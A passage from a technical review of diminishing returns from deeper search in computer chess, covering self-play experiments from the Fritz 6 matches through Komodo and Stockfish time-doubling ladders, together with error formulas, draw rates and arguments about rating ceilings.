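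Fresh moves are a better sign of progress, but they can be irrelevant to the result. A program that is a rook ahead may find a new winning move with each extra ply of search when its earlier choices would have won too. A fresh move can also be worse than the one it replaces. The count does not measure the size of an improvement, so avoiding checkmate and gaining a hundredth of a pawn each count as one change.

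Programs can change their moves less often in some groups of positions for reasons unrelated to strength. Crafty and DarkThought both did so when few pieces remained on the board. Heinz (1999), in *Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions*, found that nearly all of this drop came from fewer switches back to the move chosen two plies earlier, while the number of fresh moves was about the same as elsewhere. The rate of changes can also differ between programs on the same positions. In the openings of the test set, Crafty's rate stayed near 20% up to ply 14, while DarkThought's fell to nearly 13%. Heinz (1999), in *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions*, suggested that Crafty valued quick development more aggressively.

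### Larger samples

Testing more positions made the decline visible. Steenhuisen (2005) had Crafty search 4,500 opening positions to 18 plies and extended the searches of the older test positions to 20. The chance of a new best move fell exponentially with depth, by about the same proportion with each extra ply. The chance fell faster in positions closer to the end of the game.

In *Factors Affecting Diminishing Returns for Searching Deeper*, Guid and Bratko (2007) used more than 40,000 positions from world championship matches, taking every position after move 12. They ran Crafty and the much stronger program Rybka to 12 plies and grouped the positions by the score each program gave at that depth. The next table shows how often the preferred move changed in two of the groups.

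| Program and its score at 12 plies | Change at ply 4 | Change at ply 8 | Change at ply 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty, between 0 and 1 pawn | 34.5% | 29.9% | 23.2% |
| Crafty, 2 pawns or more | 32.3% | 24.0% | 17.9% |
| Rybka, between 0 and 1 pawn | 27.4% | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| Rybka, 2 pawns or more | 20.4% | 15.2% | 12.2% |

The first row covers 18,038 positions and has a standard error of about a third of a percentage point, so chance cannot explain the fall. The rate also fell in every other group. It was lower in clearly won positions, presumably because one move stands out or because the search soon settles on a win. A test set with many lopsided positions will therefore show fewer changes than one with balanced positions, even for the same program, so it is risky to compare the 15 to 17% in the 1997 experiment with the rates here.

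Steenhuisen's result for late positions could have been a side effect of such lopsided scores, so Guid and Bratko checked it using only positions that Crafty scored within half a pawn of equality. The phase of the game still mattered in these positions. The rate fell from 36% at ply 3 to 19% at ply 12 after move 50, but only from 36% to 25% before move 20. The amount of material on the board mattered less, and made a visible difference only when each side had fewer than 15 points left, counting a queen as 9 and a pawn as 1.

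Guid and Bratko attributed Rybka's lower rates to its better evaluation function. This agrees with Sadikov and Bratko's work on endgames, where returns began to diminish sooner when the program had more knowledge. But Rybka's unusual way of counting depth could explain much of the difference. If its reported depth is about three plies too low, as comparisons with other programs suggest, its ninth ply corresponds to Crafty's twelfth. In the 0-to-1-pawn groups, Rybka changed its move at ply 9 in 22.5% of positions, and Crafty changed its move at ply 12 in 23.2%. At shallower depths, a gap of two to four percentage points remains after this adjustment. In the journal version, Guid and Bratko (2007) added a third program, Shredder, and kept their conclusion about the evaluation function.

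The implied fall in rating gains depends heavily on which changes are counted. In the first row of the table, the rate of all changes drops by about 5% of its value per ply. If the fourth ply is worth 200 points, Newborn's formula makes the twelfth worth 134. The rate of changes to fresh moves falls much faster. Multiplying the change rate by the share of changes that are fresh gives 25.8% of positions at ply 4 and 7.5% at ply 12. Using this rate in the formula would make the twelfth ply worth only 58 points. Some of that drop follows from the definition of a fresh move, because fewer moves remain that the program has never preferred. The large samples establish that programs change their preferred move less often as they search deeper, but they don't measure the resulting loss in rating points.

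The smaller estimated decline would have been hard to detect in the early self-play matches. If the gain shrinks by 5% with each extra ply, a gain of 200 Elo points falls to about 155 over five plies, and the deeper version's expected score falls from 76% to 71%. That drop of five percentage points is about equal to the standard error of the score in an 80-game match without draws.

### Checkers, Othello and the case for a hidden decline

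Self-play matches showed diminishing returns much more clearly in checkers and Othello than in chess. Schaeffer's team matched versions of the checkers program Chinook that searched two plies apart, from 5 plies against 7 up to 19 against 21. The deeper version's advantage shrank as both searched further. Mark Brockington found the same pattern with the Othello program Keyano, in matches that went up to 11 plies. The Chinook team had suspected something like this since the 1992 match with Tinsley, and had argued from anecdotal evidence that deeper search eventually stops being worth the extra computation and that checkers was close to that point.

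Chess seemed to be the exception, because the deeper version scored 70 to 80% at every depth up to 9 plies. Junghanns and colleagues argued that the programs' frequent mistakes hid the decline in returns, and that unusually long self-play games, averaging more than 80 moves, also contributed.

The chess programs Phoenix and The Turk searched about 1,000 positions from self-play games to 9 plies, as a way to measure their mistakes. Each time a deeper search changed the best move, the new move and the change in score were recorded. The size of the score change separated real corrections from switches between nearly equal moves. The share of errors was still high at 9 plies.

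Junghanns and Schaeffer made the same case with a measure they called the noisy oracle, a source of answers that is sometimes wrong. Chess researchers have to accept some errors because nobody knows the best move in most positions, and a deeper search is usually the best available judge. Junghanns and Schaeffer applied the measure to chess, checkers and Othello, and concluded that one account of the trade-off between search and knowledge fit all three. They argued that the straight line in chess came from properties of the game and of its programs.

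A simple model, again with invented numbers, shows how frequent mistakes and long games could produce that line. Suppose the first player to make a decisive mistake loses, and a game without one is a draw. A program makes such a mistake on 10% of its moves, and each extra ply of search divides that rate by four. The next table gives the program's score against a version that searches one ply less, for games in which each side has 80 chances to make a decisive mistake and for games with only 15.

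| Mistakes per 100 moves, shallower version | Mistakes per 100 moves, deeper version | Deeper version's score, 80 chances | Deeper version's score, 15 chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 80% | 76% |
| 2.5 | 0.63 | 78% | 61% |
| 0.63 | 0.16 | 64% | 53% |
| 0.16 | 0.04 | 54% | 51% |

The first extra ply removes 7.5 mistakes per 100 moves and the second fewer than 2, yet the score in the long games barely changes. Nearly every long game still contains a decisive mistake, and the shallower version makes four out of five of these mistakes. The score falls towards 50% only when mistakes become rare and most games are drawn. This happens one or two plies sooner in the short games.

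If chess works like this, both sides were partly right. Returns diminish from the start when measured in corrected mistakes, but almost not at all in rating points until the programs become good enough. So at 9 plies there may have been little decline in rating gains to hide. The argument of Junghanns, Schaeffer and their colleagues is more useful as a prediction that rating gains would fall once programs searched deeper and made fewer mistakes.

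### The objections

Heinz welcomed the attempt to explain the chess results but was not convinced that the claims would survive rigorous methodological and statistical testing. He objected that nobody had yet demonstrated the decline in chess matches long enough to rule out chance, though he did not argue that the returns were constant. The go-deep evidence was also indirect, since it depended on treating changes of move or score as mistakes.

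Guid (2010), in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, argues that scores from different depths are not directly comparable. As a program searches deeper in a won position, its score tends to climb towards the eventual win, even if the first score pointed to the right move. A researcher who treated every such change as a corrected error would therefore count too many errors. In the positions that Crafty scored at 2 pawns or more, the average rose from 2.64 pawns at ply 3 to 3.68 at ply 12. Guid and Bratko chose these positions for their high scores at ply 12, which probably explains part of the rise.

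The checkers results had their own statistical problem. In an online forum message, *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, Fierz (2003) recalled calculating the error margins of the Chinook matches. With 40 games per match, the margins were 5 or 6 percentage points, too large for the published decline to be statistically significant. Fierz, who had written a checkers program, then repeated the experiment with much longer matches and found a statistically significant decline. The message gives no scores or match lengths, but the result is still considerable evidence because it came from a critic using a different program.

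Fierz accepted that returns diminished in checkers but doubted that this would carry over to chess. Checkers players must capture when they can, so pieces disappear quickly. Checkers programs also have endgame databases that give the correct result of every position with few pieces left. By 1994 the Chinook team had covered all endings with eight pieces, and a program could reach them in its search from the opening position. The program therefore had perhaps 10 to 20 moves in which it could make a mistake.

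In Fierz's rough example, searching ten plies deeper might cut the number of dangerous moves in a checkers game from 20 to 10. In chess, where programs hardly ever reached their databases so early, it might cut the number from 100 to 90. Checkers could then show falling gains even if each extra ply reduced the rate of bad moves as much as the one before. The same reasoning applies to Othello, where the board starts with only 60 empty squares and a player makes about 30 moves.

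Given this explanation, Fierz expected no such decline in chess. The model above suggests that long games only postpone the decline, because sufficiently accurate programs make few decisive mistakes even with 80 chances to go wrong. Heinz had already reported falling gains in chess before Fierz wrote, based on matches of more than a thousand games each between copies of Fritz 6.

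## The large self-play experiment with Fritz 6, 2000 to 2003

### How many games a match needs

Before playing those matches, Heinz worked out how long they had to be. *Self-Play Experiments Revisited* (Heinz, 2000) reanalysed the best-known self-play results in chess, checkers and Othello, and found that none of them demonstrated diminishing returns with any confidence. On this analysis, chess was not an exception among the three games.

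The calculation needs only the scoring rate w and the number of games n. The standard error of the scoring rate is

s(w) = √( w · (1 − w) / n )

and a range of 1.96 standard errors on each side gives 95% confidence. For a 20-game match that ends 15–5, w is 0.75 and

s = √( 0.75 · 0.25 / 20 ) ≈ 0.097

The 95% range is therefore 19 percentage points either way, from about 56% to 94%, or about 40 to 480 rating points. All of Belle's matches were this long. Heinz also limits the formula to matches in which each side scores more than four points, a condition that Belle's first match narrowly fails because it ended 16–4.

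Playing more games narrows the 95% range slowly, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of games. At a score of 70%, the range is about 67 rating points wide after 500 games and 47 after 1,000. In the discussion Arsenault started, Heinz had given figures that agree with these widths, of 500 games for a difference of 70 points and 1,000 for one of 40 to 50.

Heinz conjectured that 400 games per version would be enough to show that the gain falls, and that at least 1,000 would be needed to measure how fast it falls. With 400 games in each match, the 95% ranges of two matches do not overlap if the score drops from 75% to 66%. With 1,000 games, a drop from 75% to 69% is enough.

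Heinz's formula treats each draw as half a win and half a loss, which overstates the error. Haworth, in *Self-Play*, a 2003 note in the journal of the International Computer Games Association, derived the exact version. If d is the share of draws, then

s(w) = √( ( w · (1 − w) − d/4 ) / n )

A draw is closer to the average result than a win or a loss is, so draws make the total score less variable. If every game is drawn, the exact error is zero, while Heinz's formula gives the largest error possible for that number of games. For a score of 62% with 53% draws, the exact error is a third smaller than Heinz's. His ranges were therefore too wide, especially in matches with many draws, and his conclusions from them were cautious.

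### The design

In February 1999 Arsenault had proposed almost the same experiment to a newsgroup. Fritz would play itself at 6 plies against 5, then 7 against 6, and so on, to see whether the deeper side's share of wins fell. Arsenault guessed that 16 games per match would give 95% confidence, but Heinz answered that it would take at least 500 to 1,000. Another obstacle was that Fritz could then play engine matches only at fixed times, not fixed depths.

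ChessBase, the publisher of Fritz, added handicap self-play to Fritz 6 at Heinz's request. Heinz wanted an experiment that other people could repeat, and anyone with a PC could buy Fritz 6, which was one of the strongest programs of its time. All the earlier chess experiments had used the researchers' own programs, and several had needed special hardware.

In each of seven matches, covering depths from 5 to 12 plies, one copy of the program searched one ply deeper than the other. Heinz ran the matches from December 1999 on several PCs with 300 to 500 MHz processors. The differences in speed did not matter because the search depths were fixed. By May 2000 the matches had produced 14,650 games, with 1,050 to 3,000 per match.

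Both copies had 32 megabytes of memory for storing the results of earlier searches. Heinz decided against giving the deeper copy more memory, although that would have saved time. He switched off endgame databases, learning from earlier games, thinking on the opponent's time and early resignation. He also set Fritz's "contempt" value, which can make it avoid draws, to zero.

A program that searches to a fixed depth tends to repeat the same game from the same starting position, so variety between games had to come from the opening book, a stored library of opening moves. Fritz chose lines from the book at random, with the variety setting at its maximum, and the two copies played each opening twice, swapping colours for the second game.

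Heinz checked the book with a calibration match of 2,500 games between identical copies searching 8 plies. White won 742, drew 1,086 and lost 672, a score of 51.4% with a standard error of one percentage point. He concluded that the book was fair to both colours. When he later extended the match to 3,000 games, White's score rose to 52.3%. By Haworth's formula, that is more than three standard errors above 50%, so White probably had an edge, worth about 16 rating points. This edge would not have distorted the other seven matches, because the copies alternated colours.

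Heinz used the looser meaning of "fixed depth", a set number of rounds of iterative deepening, and left Fritz's extensions and reductions on. The experiment therefore tested Fritz as people used it, but did not show how much extra work each ply required.

### The gain falls

The next table gives the results as they stood in May 2000, from the deeper copy's side.

| Plies | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score | Rating difference |
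|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 71.5% | +159 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 72.5% | +169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 68.8% | +137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 66.4% | +118 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 65.6% | +112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 64.1% | +101 |
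| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 61.9% | +84 |

From the seventh ply to the twelfth, the gain halved. To test whether chance could explain this, Heinz calculated a 95% range for each match and looked for ranges that did not overlap. The two shallowest matches have lower limits of 69.9% and 71.0%, and none of the four deepest has an upper limit above 68.5%. This rules out a constant gain over the whole span at 95% confidence. Heinz's summary also puts 8 plies in the shallow group, but the range for 8 against 7 runs from 67.1% to 70.5% and overlaps with ranges from both shallower and deeper matches.

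The May 2000 data did not establish the shape of the decline in gain per ply. The gain could have stayed at about 147 points per ply up to 8 plies, then dropped once to about 105 and stayed there. Heinz thought this highly unlikely because the scores fell so steadily, but he could not rule it out.

He then extended all the matches to 3,000 games, for a total of 24,000 including the calibration match. Haworth reanalysed these final results using the smaller errors. He also replaced the test for overlapping ranges. That test is stricter than necessary because the standard error of the difference between the scores of two independent matches is √(s₁² + s₂²), which is less than s₁ + s₂. The last column of the next table gives his confidence that each score is really lower than the one in the row above.

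| Plies | Final score | Rating difference | Confidence in a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 71.5% | +159 | – |
| 7 against 6 | 72.5% | +169 | 11.2% |
| 8 against 7 | 68.8% | +137 | 100.0% |
| 9 against 8 | 68.4% | +134 | 68.4% |
| 10 against 9 | 65.9% | +115 | 99.8% |
| 11 against 10 | 62.9% | +92 | 100.0% |
| 12 against 11 | 61.8% | +84 | 89.5% |

The single step no longer fits the results, because the gain clearly falls again after 9 plies and after 10. Haworth suggested comparing matches two plies apart, to allow for a possible difference between odd and even depths. In both series (6, 8, 10, 12 and 7, 9, 11), the score falls from each depth to the next with more than 99.9% confidence.

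In May 2000, the deeper copy in the match between 9 and 8 plies had 1,093 wins, 1,133 draws and 274 losses. In the final table it has 1,433, 1,235 and 332. If Heinz simply added 500 games, the deeper copy won 340 of them and drew 102, scoring 78%, compared with 66% in the first 2,500. The difference is about seven standard errors, far too large for chance. Either Heinz replaced some of the earlier games, the conditions changed, or one of the tables contains a mistake. The overall decline does not depend on this match, although the apparent pause in it between the eighth and ninth plies does.

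### Draws, and the share of decisive games

As both copies searched further, the deeper copy won less often but did not lose more often. Its losses stayed near 11% of all games, and Haworth listed the lack of any trend in them as an open question. In the final results, decisive games fell from 64% of all games at 7 against 6 plies to 47% at 12 against 11, while the shallower copy's share of decisive games rose from 15% to 25%. These two changes nearly cancel out, so the shallower copy won 10 to 12% of all games throughout.

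Changes in the share of draws and in the split of decisive games between wins and losses reduced the measured gain by similar amounts. Between the seventh and twelfth plies, the change in draws alone would have lowered the gain from 169 points to about 118, and the change in the split alone would have lowered it to about 117.

Junghanns, Schaeffer and their colleagues argued that frequent mistakes had hidden a decline in the gains from deeper search. They would expect more draws and smaller rating gains as mistakes become rare, and Fritz's results show both. Game length cannot explain these changes, because the games averaged 63 to 68 moves at every depth. But rarer mistakes alone would not change how often the deeper-searching copy wins the decisive games. If the first player to make a decisive mistake loses, as the simple model assumes, the odds in decisive games equal the ratio between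 the two copies' rates of mistakes. That ratio was 5.6 to 1 for the seventh ply and 3 to 1 for the twelfth, so the seventh removed about 82% of the decisive mistakes and the twelfth only about 67%. Later plies seem to have corrected a smaller proportion of the mistakes that remained.

Heinz (2000) called the result "stunning" in *A New Self-Play Experiment*, a message to the online Computer Chess Club. On the same day, Uri Blass offered a more mundane explanation for the draws. He argued that some opening lines lead to a draw unless one side makes a stupid mistake. Programs still make such mistakes when they search 5 or 6 plies, but not beyond 10, and searching deeper cannot win a drawn position. Blass had seen games on the Swedish rating list in which the players left the opening book with nothing better to do than repeat moves.

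Blass's point about how far the result generalises is fair. A book of sharper openings would probably have produced fewer draws and a slower decline. But the choice of openings does not explain why the deeper copy also won a smaller share of the decisive games.

### Plies, doublings and the shape of the curve

Heinz reported his results in rating points per ply, and his memo gives no node counts for converting them to points per doubling. If each ply multiplied the work by the same factor throughout, the gain per doubling halved along with the gain per ply. For the gain per doubling to have stayed constant, the branching factor would have had to fall to its square root between the seventh ply and the twelfth, for example from 5 to 2.2. That is a very large drop for a program that used the same rules for extending and cutting lines at every depth, so the gain per doubling probably fell too,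 though perhaps by less than half.

Three simple curves for the decline come within 15 points of every final result from 7 to 12 plies. They soon diverge beyond that range, so any forecast depends on which curve is used.

| Gain from each further ply | Gain at ply 15 | Gain at ply 20 | Total gain from ply 12 to ply 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 17 points each time | 33 | 0 | 166 |
| Falls by 13% each time | 55 | 27 | 377 |
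| Follows 1,050 · ln(depth) | 72 | 54 | 536 |

In the last row, the rating grows with the natural logarithm of the depth, so the gain from each extra ply is roughly 1,050 divided by the depth. Heinz had listed the work that could distinguish such curves: more games at the same depths, searches beyond 12 plies, and tests with other programs to check that the decline was not peculiar to Fritz.

The shallow end of the curve is also uncertain. The gain was 10 points higher at the seventh ply than at the sixth, and Haworth asked whether an extra ply might become more valuable before it becomes less so. The difference is only 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance. *Game Self-Play with Pure Monte-Carlo* (Althoefer, 2010) reports a similar pattern in programs that choose moves by playing out random games. When both sides had very little computation, the better-equipped side's score could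 be closer to 50% than when both had somewhat more, presumably because with so few random games both sides play almost at random.

### Follow-ups and a later repetition

Heinz (2001) included the Fritz experiment in a short survey of research that built on Thompson's matches with Belle. Heinz (2003) returned to the method, including duplicate games, opening books and the comparison of search depths. Duplicates matter because the error formula assumes that every game is new evidence. If a tenth of the games in a 3,000-game match were copies of others, the match would provide only as much information as 2,700 games, and the error would be about 5% larger.

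The same article discusses two features of chess programs that could affect the measured value of a ply. The first is the transposition table, which stores positions the program has already searched. When both copies have the same amount of memory, the deeper search fills its table faster and loses more of the stored results. In games played at a fixed search depth, this mostly slows the search. The second is preprocessing at the root, in which a program adjusts parts of its evaluation function to the position on the board before it starts to search. At 12 plies, the positions it evaluates may look quite different from the root position, so some of the fall in the gain could come from outdated evaluation, which a program that evaluated every position afresh would avoid.

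Programmers later repeated the test with other engines in an online discussion, which Schröder started in *Diminishing return* with results from the program ProDeo. The copy searching 15 plies finished 93 Elo points ahead of the copy searching 14. The match had only 101 games, so the 95% range is about 30 to 170 points, and the result shows little more than that the extra ply still helped.

Daniel Shawul's results in the same discussion are much stronger evidence. Shawul had the engine Scorpio play itself at every depth from 6 to 15 plies, in about 59,000 games, and fitted ratings to all the games together. The gains from the seventh ply to the fifteenth were 154, 135, 122, 114, 100, 93, 84, 70 and 71 points. At the depths both programs covered, these gains are within 15 points of Fritz's. Some of that agreement must be luck, because a nominal ply represents different amounts of search in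 different programs. Still, the agreement makes it unlikely that a peculiarity of Fritz caused the decline.

Scorpio's ratings closely fit 1,037 · ln(depth), with almost the same coefficient as the Fritz results. Its 71-point gain at the fifteenth ply is close to the 72 in the last row of the table above and much larger than the 33 and 55 in the other two rows.

The participants disagreed about whether this counted as diminishing returns. Shawul thought it did not, or not significantly, because the fitted curve showed no sign of levelling off and would eventually pass 20,000 points. Another participant replied that this would take a search of more than 200 million plies. By the usual definition in this literature, returns were diminishing, since the gain per ply had fallen by more than half. The real curve must eventually fall below the logarithmic one, because playing strength has an upper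 limit and a logarithmic curve does not, but Scorpio's matches showed no visible drop below it by 15 plies.

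## What a doubling is worth to later engines, 2008 to 2026

### Cheaper plies

Belle searched every legal move to roughly the same depth. By 2008 the leading programs relied mainly on two techniques to search most moves much less deeply than the few that looked promising.

The first is null-move pruning. Before searching a position in full, the program has the side to move skip its turn, then searches the opponent's replies a few plies less deeply than usual. If the position is still so good for the side that passed that the opponent would have avoided it, the program skips the full search. This works because making a move is nearly always better than passing. It can fail in zugzwang, where every move makes the position worse, so programs usually switch the technique off when few pieces remain.

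The second technique, late move reductions, relies on good move ordering. The program searches the first few moves on its sorted list to full depth and the later ones less deeply. If a later move scores surprisingly well, the program searches it again at full depth. The reductions are usually larger when more depth remains and for moves further down the list.

Schröder, who wrote ProDeo, described the effect in a 2013 discussion, *Elo points gain from doubling time*. He estimated that the branching factor had fallen from 3–4 twenty years earlier to 1.5–2. It has since fallen further in Stockfish, a free engine that many programmers develop together. *Useful data*, a page on the Stockfish developers' wiki, lists how many nodes each version needs to reach each depth from the starting position. The next table gives the average growth in nodes per ply, calculated from those counts.

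| Depth | Stockfish 9 (2018) | Stockfish 17 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 plies | 1.73 | 1.67 |
| 20 to 30 plies | 1.41 | 1.26 |
| 30 to 40 plies | 1.33 | 1.21 |

Doubling the search effort adds more than three and a half plies at a factor of 1.21, compared with 0.4 at Belle's factor of 5.5. The node counts come from a single position, so the exact factors would differ in other positions, but the gap between versions is large. Stockfish 10 needs about 338 times as many nodes as Stockfish 17 to reach 49 plies.

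A ply therefore means something different in each program. Schröder's *Experiments*, a collection of short articles, includes matches in which ProDeo, a much weaker program, and Stockfish 8 searched to the same nominal depth. ProDeo scored 92% at 4 plies, 44% at 10 and 30% at 12. At shallow depths Stockfish skips so much that it misses simple tactics. It makes up for this by searching much deeper in the same time.

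As each extra ply came to require less computation, it also added fewer Elo points. In 2013 Diogo Ferreira linked the search depth of the engine Houdini 1.5a to human ratings and found a gain of about 66 points per ply, a third of what most early experimenters had measured. In jack512's discussion *Computer Chess Strength*, Hyatt estimated that an extra ply adds about 50 points and a doubling of time adds 50 to 70. He explained that a ply of selective search adds some inaccuracy along with the depth.

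In Schröder's matches between copies of Stockfish 9, how much the gains shrink with depth depends on the unit. Each extra ply added an average of 92 points between 10 and 20 plies but only 31 between 20 and 30, a fall of two-thirds. Using the branching factors in the table, that is about 116 points per doubling in the first range and 63 in the second, a fall of a little under half. The figure of 63 is rough because the last few matches had only 100 games each.

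Heavier pruning at greater depth could cause some of the decline, as a participant suggested in the 2009 discussion *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth*. It can't be the whole cause, because ProDeo, which Schröder calls old-fashioned, shows a decline too. Its gain per ply fell from 244 points for the fifth ply to between 76 and 102 for each ply from the thirteenth to the sixteenth.

### Houdini, Komodo and Stockfish against themselves

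The clearest measurements after Fritz 6 come from series of matches in which a program plays a copy of itself with twice the nodes or time, then that copy plays one with twice as much again, and so on. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos (2013) did this with Houdini 3, one of the strongest engines of the time. The matches with the fewest nodes had about 5,000 games each.

| Nodes per move, slower copy | Points gained by doubling |
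|---|---|
| 2,000 | 303 |
| 4,000 | 280 |
| 8,000 | 237 |
| 16,000 | 208 |
| 32,000 | 179 |
| 64,000 | 156 |
| 128,000 | 136 |
| 256,000 | 134 |
| 512,000 | 115 |
| 1 million | 93 |
| 2 million | 79 |

The eleven doublings add 1,920 points in total. On average, each adds about 13% less than the one before. Because Laskos fixed the number of nodes rather than the depth, this decline needs no correction for the branching factor. The Fritz results had made it only probable that the gain per doubling falls as well as the gain per ply, and these results confirm it.

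The ladder also helps explain why the old rule of 100 points per doubling lasted so long. Belle examined about 2 million positions in an 8-ply search, and its gain at that depth was close to the 79 to 93 points that Houdini gained at 1 to 2 million nodes. Uski was stunned that engines 1,000 points stronger than those of 20 years earlier still gained 70 points or more from a doubling. With a few thousand nodes per move, though, Houdini gained two or three times as much as Belle had.

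Andreas Strangmüller repeated the test in 2016 with another leading engine, Komodo 9.3, but doubled the time instead of the nodes. Each match had 3,000 games, from 1,500 opening positions. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics* gives the results below. A time of 10+0.1 means 10 seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move.

| Slower copy's time | Points gained by doubling | Won by faster copy | Drawn | Lost by faster copy |
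|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10+0.1 | 144 | 45.0% | 49.2% | 5.8% |
| 20+0.2 | 133 | 41.3% | 54.0% | 4.7% |
| 40+0.4 | 112 | 36.7% | 57.9% | 5.4% |
| 80+0.8 | 101 | 32.7% | 63.0% | 4.3% |
| 160+1.6 | 93 | 30.5% | 65.3% | 4.2% |
| 320+3.2 | 73 | 25.2% | 70.5% | 4.4% |
| 640+6.4 | 59 | 21.8% | 73.2% | 5.1% |
| 1280+12.8 | 51 | 19.0% | 76.6% | 4.4% |

The average decline here is 14% per doubling, nearly the same as Houdini's. Stockfish 9's gains shrank similarly in Schröder's matches. It gained 109 points when its time for 40 moves rose from 15 to 30 seconds, 66 when it rose from two to four minutes, and 45 when it rose from 20 to 40 minutes. The last match had only 100 games.

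The lowest figure from this period, 14 Elo, comes from Hippke (2021), *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Hippke ran a ladder with Stockfish 8 to estimate how strong it would have been on older computers. The 14 Elo is from the match at the fastest speed, where a copy with 90 seconds beat a copy with 45. That match had only 100 games, so its standard error was between about 15 Elo, if four games in five were draws, and 35, if none were. The result is compatible with a gain of zero or of 40. The matches in the second half of the ladder had 1,000 games each, but the speeds there were lower and the gains much larger. The gain fell below 70 Elo at roughly 1 million nodes per move, compared with roughly 4 million for Houdini.

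All these ladders use self-play, which had exaggerated the value of a ply in the games between Hitech and Lotech. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on Komodo, found a natural experiment that avoids this problem. The CCRL rating list included 32-bit and 64-bit editions of seven Komodo versions. The two editions of each version played identically except that the 64-bit one ran almost exactly twice as fast, and both were tested against many other engines. At 40 moves in 40 minutes, the faster edition was rated 71 Elo higher on average, with differences ranging from 62 to 82 across the seven versions. In games ten times as fast, the difference was about 90 Elo.

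Laskos's self-play results predicted gains of 62 and 98 points at the same two speeds. For engines of that time, self-play therefore exaggerated the gain little, if at all, compared with play against other engines. This weakens the case that the choice of opponents explains the Swedish list's 35 points, although Komodo's rivals on CCRL were more like it than a human is.

After seeing Kaufman's figures, Laskos fitted a simple formula to the gain from doubling:

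gain = 100 · t^(−0.15)

Here t is the time per move in seconds before the doubling, on one core of a 2013 processor. The formula gives 100 points at one second, 67 at 15 seconds and 46 at the tournament pace of three minutes. Assuming a game lasts 60 moves, the formula predicts 122 and 59 points for the first and last rows of the Komodo table. The actual decline was somewhat steeper.

A single figure for the value of a doubling means little without the time per move. In the 2009 discussion, Laskos estimated the value at around 70 Elo and forecast 50 for 2017. Regan (2014), in *The New Chess World Champion*, wrote that the usual estimate had dropped from 50 to about 30 in ten years. Komodo's results in 2016 ranged from 144 Elo per doubling in fast games to 51 in slow ones. On those results, Laskos's forecast was good for slow games but far too low for fast ones.

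### More draws, or less improvement

In the Komodo matches, the faster copy won less and less often, but draws replaced the wins and its share of losses hardly changed. The rise in draws alone would have reduced the gain from 144 Elo points to 63. The faster copy's share of decisive games also fell, from 89% to 81%, which alone would have reduced the gain to 114. Draws therefore account for most of the decline, whereas with Fritz 6 the two changes mattered about equally.

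Dann Corbit replied to Strangmüller's *Doubling of time control* that the results showed a flaw in the Elo model, since an engine that searches for an hour obviously finds better moves than one that searches for a second. Elo gains can fall even as the moves improve, because they measure how much more often the better moves change a result.

H. G. Muller, another chess programmer, gave an example of how a rating difference can hide how often a player loses. Suppose one player wins 9.9% of games against an opponent, draws 90% and loses 0.1%. Another wins 10.9%, draws 88% and loses 1.1%. Both score 54.9%, which puts them about 35 rating points above the opponent, but the second player loses eleven times as often. Sven Schüle objected that players who nearly always draw are about equal, so a small difference is correct. Don Dailey, Komodo's original author, took a position between them. He said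 that a rating measures performance, so the difference stays small when the weaker player can draw most games, even if the stronger one is in some sense far superior.

Draws have become very common among strong engines. Schröder counted them in games on the CCRL list at 40 moves in 40 minutes. They made up 63% of games in the group from 3200 points, 75% in the group from 3300 and 85% in the group from 3400, though the last group had only 203 games. In the finals of five seasons of TCEC, an engine championship with powerful computers and long games, 89% of games were draws. Among humans rated 2500 or more, about 52% were.

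Software improvements also add fewer rating points when games are longer. Between version 12 in 2020 and version 18 in January 2026, Stockfish gained 227 points on the Computer Chess Index's short-game list and 135 on its list for very long games. But for two of three earlier updates, the developers measured slightly larger gains in longer games.

Schröder (2021), in *Stockfish and Dragon time odds matches*, found one of the highest draw rates. Stockfish 14 with two seconds per move was only 37 Elo stronger than the same engine with one second, and 841 of their 1,000 games were draws. But the slower-moving copy won 133 games and lost 26, about five wins for every loss. If it had won the same share of decisive games but drawn only 49% of all games, as Komodo did in its fastest match, it would have gained 124 Elo.

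The openings in this match made draws more likely. Every game that Kaufman saw began with a harmless move by an edge pawn or the pawn next to it, which left the sides almost exactly equal. Kaufman pointed out that the usual first moves give White a noticeable advantage and produce more wins. He thought the same doubling could be worth 100 points or more with seriously unbalanced openings.

### Arguments for a ceiling

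Regan used draws to argue that ratings have an upper limit. Suppose a human rated 2800 can draw one game in 50 against an engine and loses the rest. The human scores 1%, which the logistic formula converts to a 798-point difference, so the engine's rating against that player can't go above about 3600. For the engine to reach 4000, the human would have to draw only one game in 500.

Regan thought the argument even stronger for games between programs. The best programs of 2014 had ratings of about 3300. If they could already draw one game in five against any opponent, they would score at least 10%, which corresponds to a rating 382 points below the opponent's. Even a perfect player would then have a rating under 3700. The calculation is sound, but it depends on the assumed draw rate against perfect play, which no one has measured.

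More recent estimates of the ceiling are no more certain. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, puts it at about 4000, arguing that chess is a draw and that a strong enough player can always get one. This would explain why a limit exists, but not why it should be 4000. A reader replied that an estimate made around 2010 by extrapolating draw rates had put the ceiling at 3800, and that 3700 might be closer.

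Curve fitting gives equally uncertain limits. One participant in Strangmüller's discussion fitted the Komodo results with a curve that levels off, and predicted gains of 33, 20, 11 and 7 points from the next four doublings. If the gains had instead kept shrinking by 14% per doubling, the same four doublings would have added about 44, 38, 33 and 28 points.

In a 2020 contribution to that discussion, Laskos withdrew earlier general statements about the gain from doubling and about a limiting rating. Both depend on the openings, the opponents and the way the rating formula treats draws. A perfect player might not have the highest rating. A database that gave the correct result of every position would never lose from a drawn starting position, but if it didn't distinguish difficult draws from easy ones, it might let weaker opponents draw. An imperfect engine that sets traps could win more games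 against those opponents and get a higher rating.

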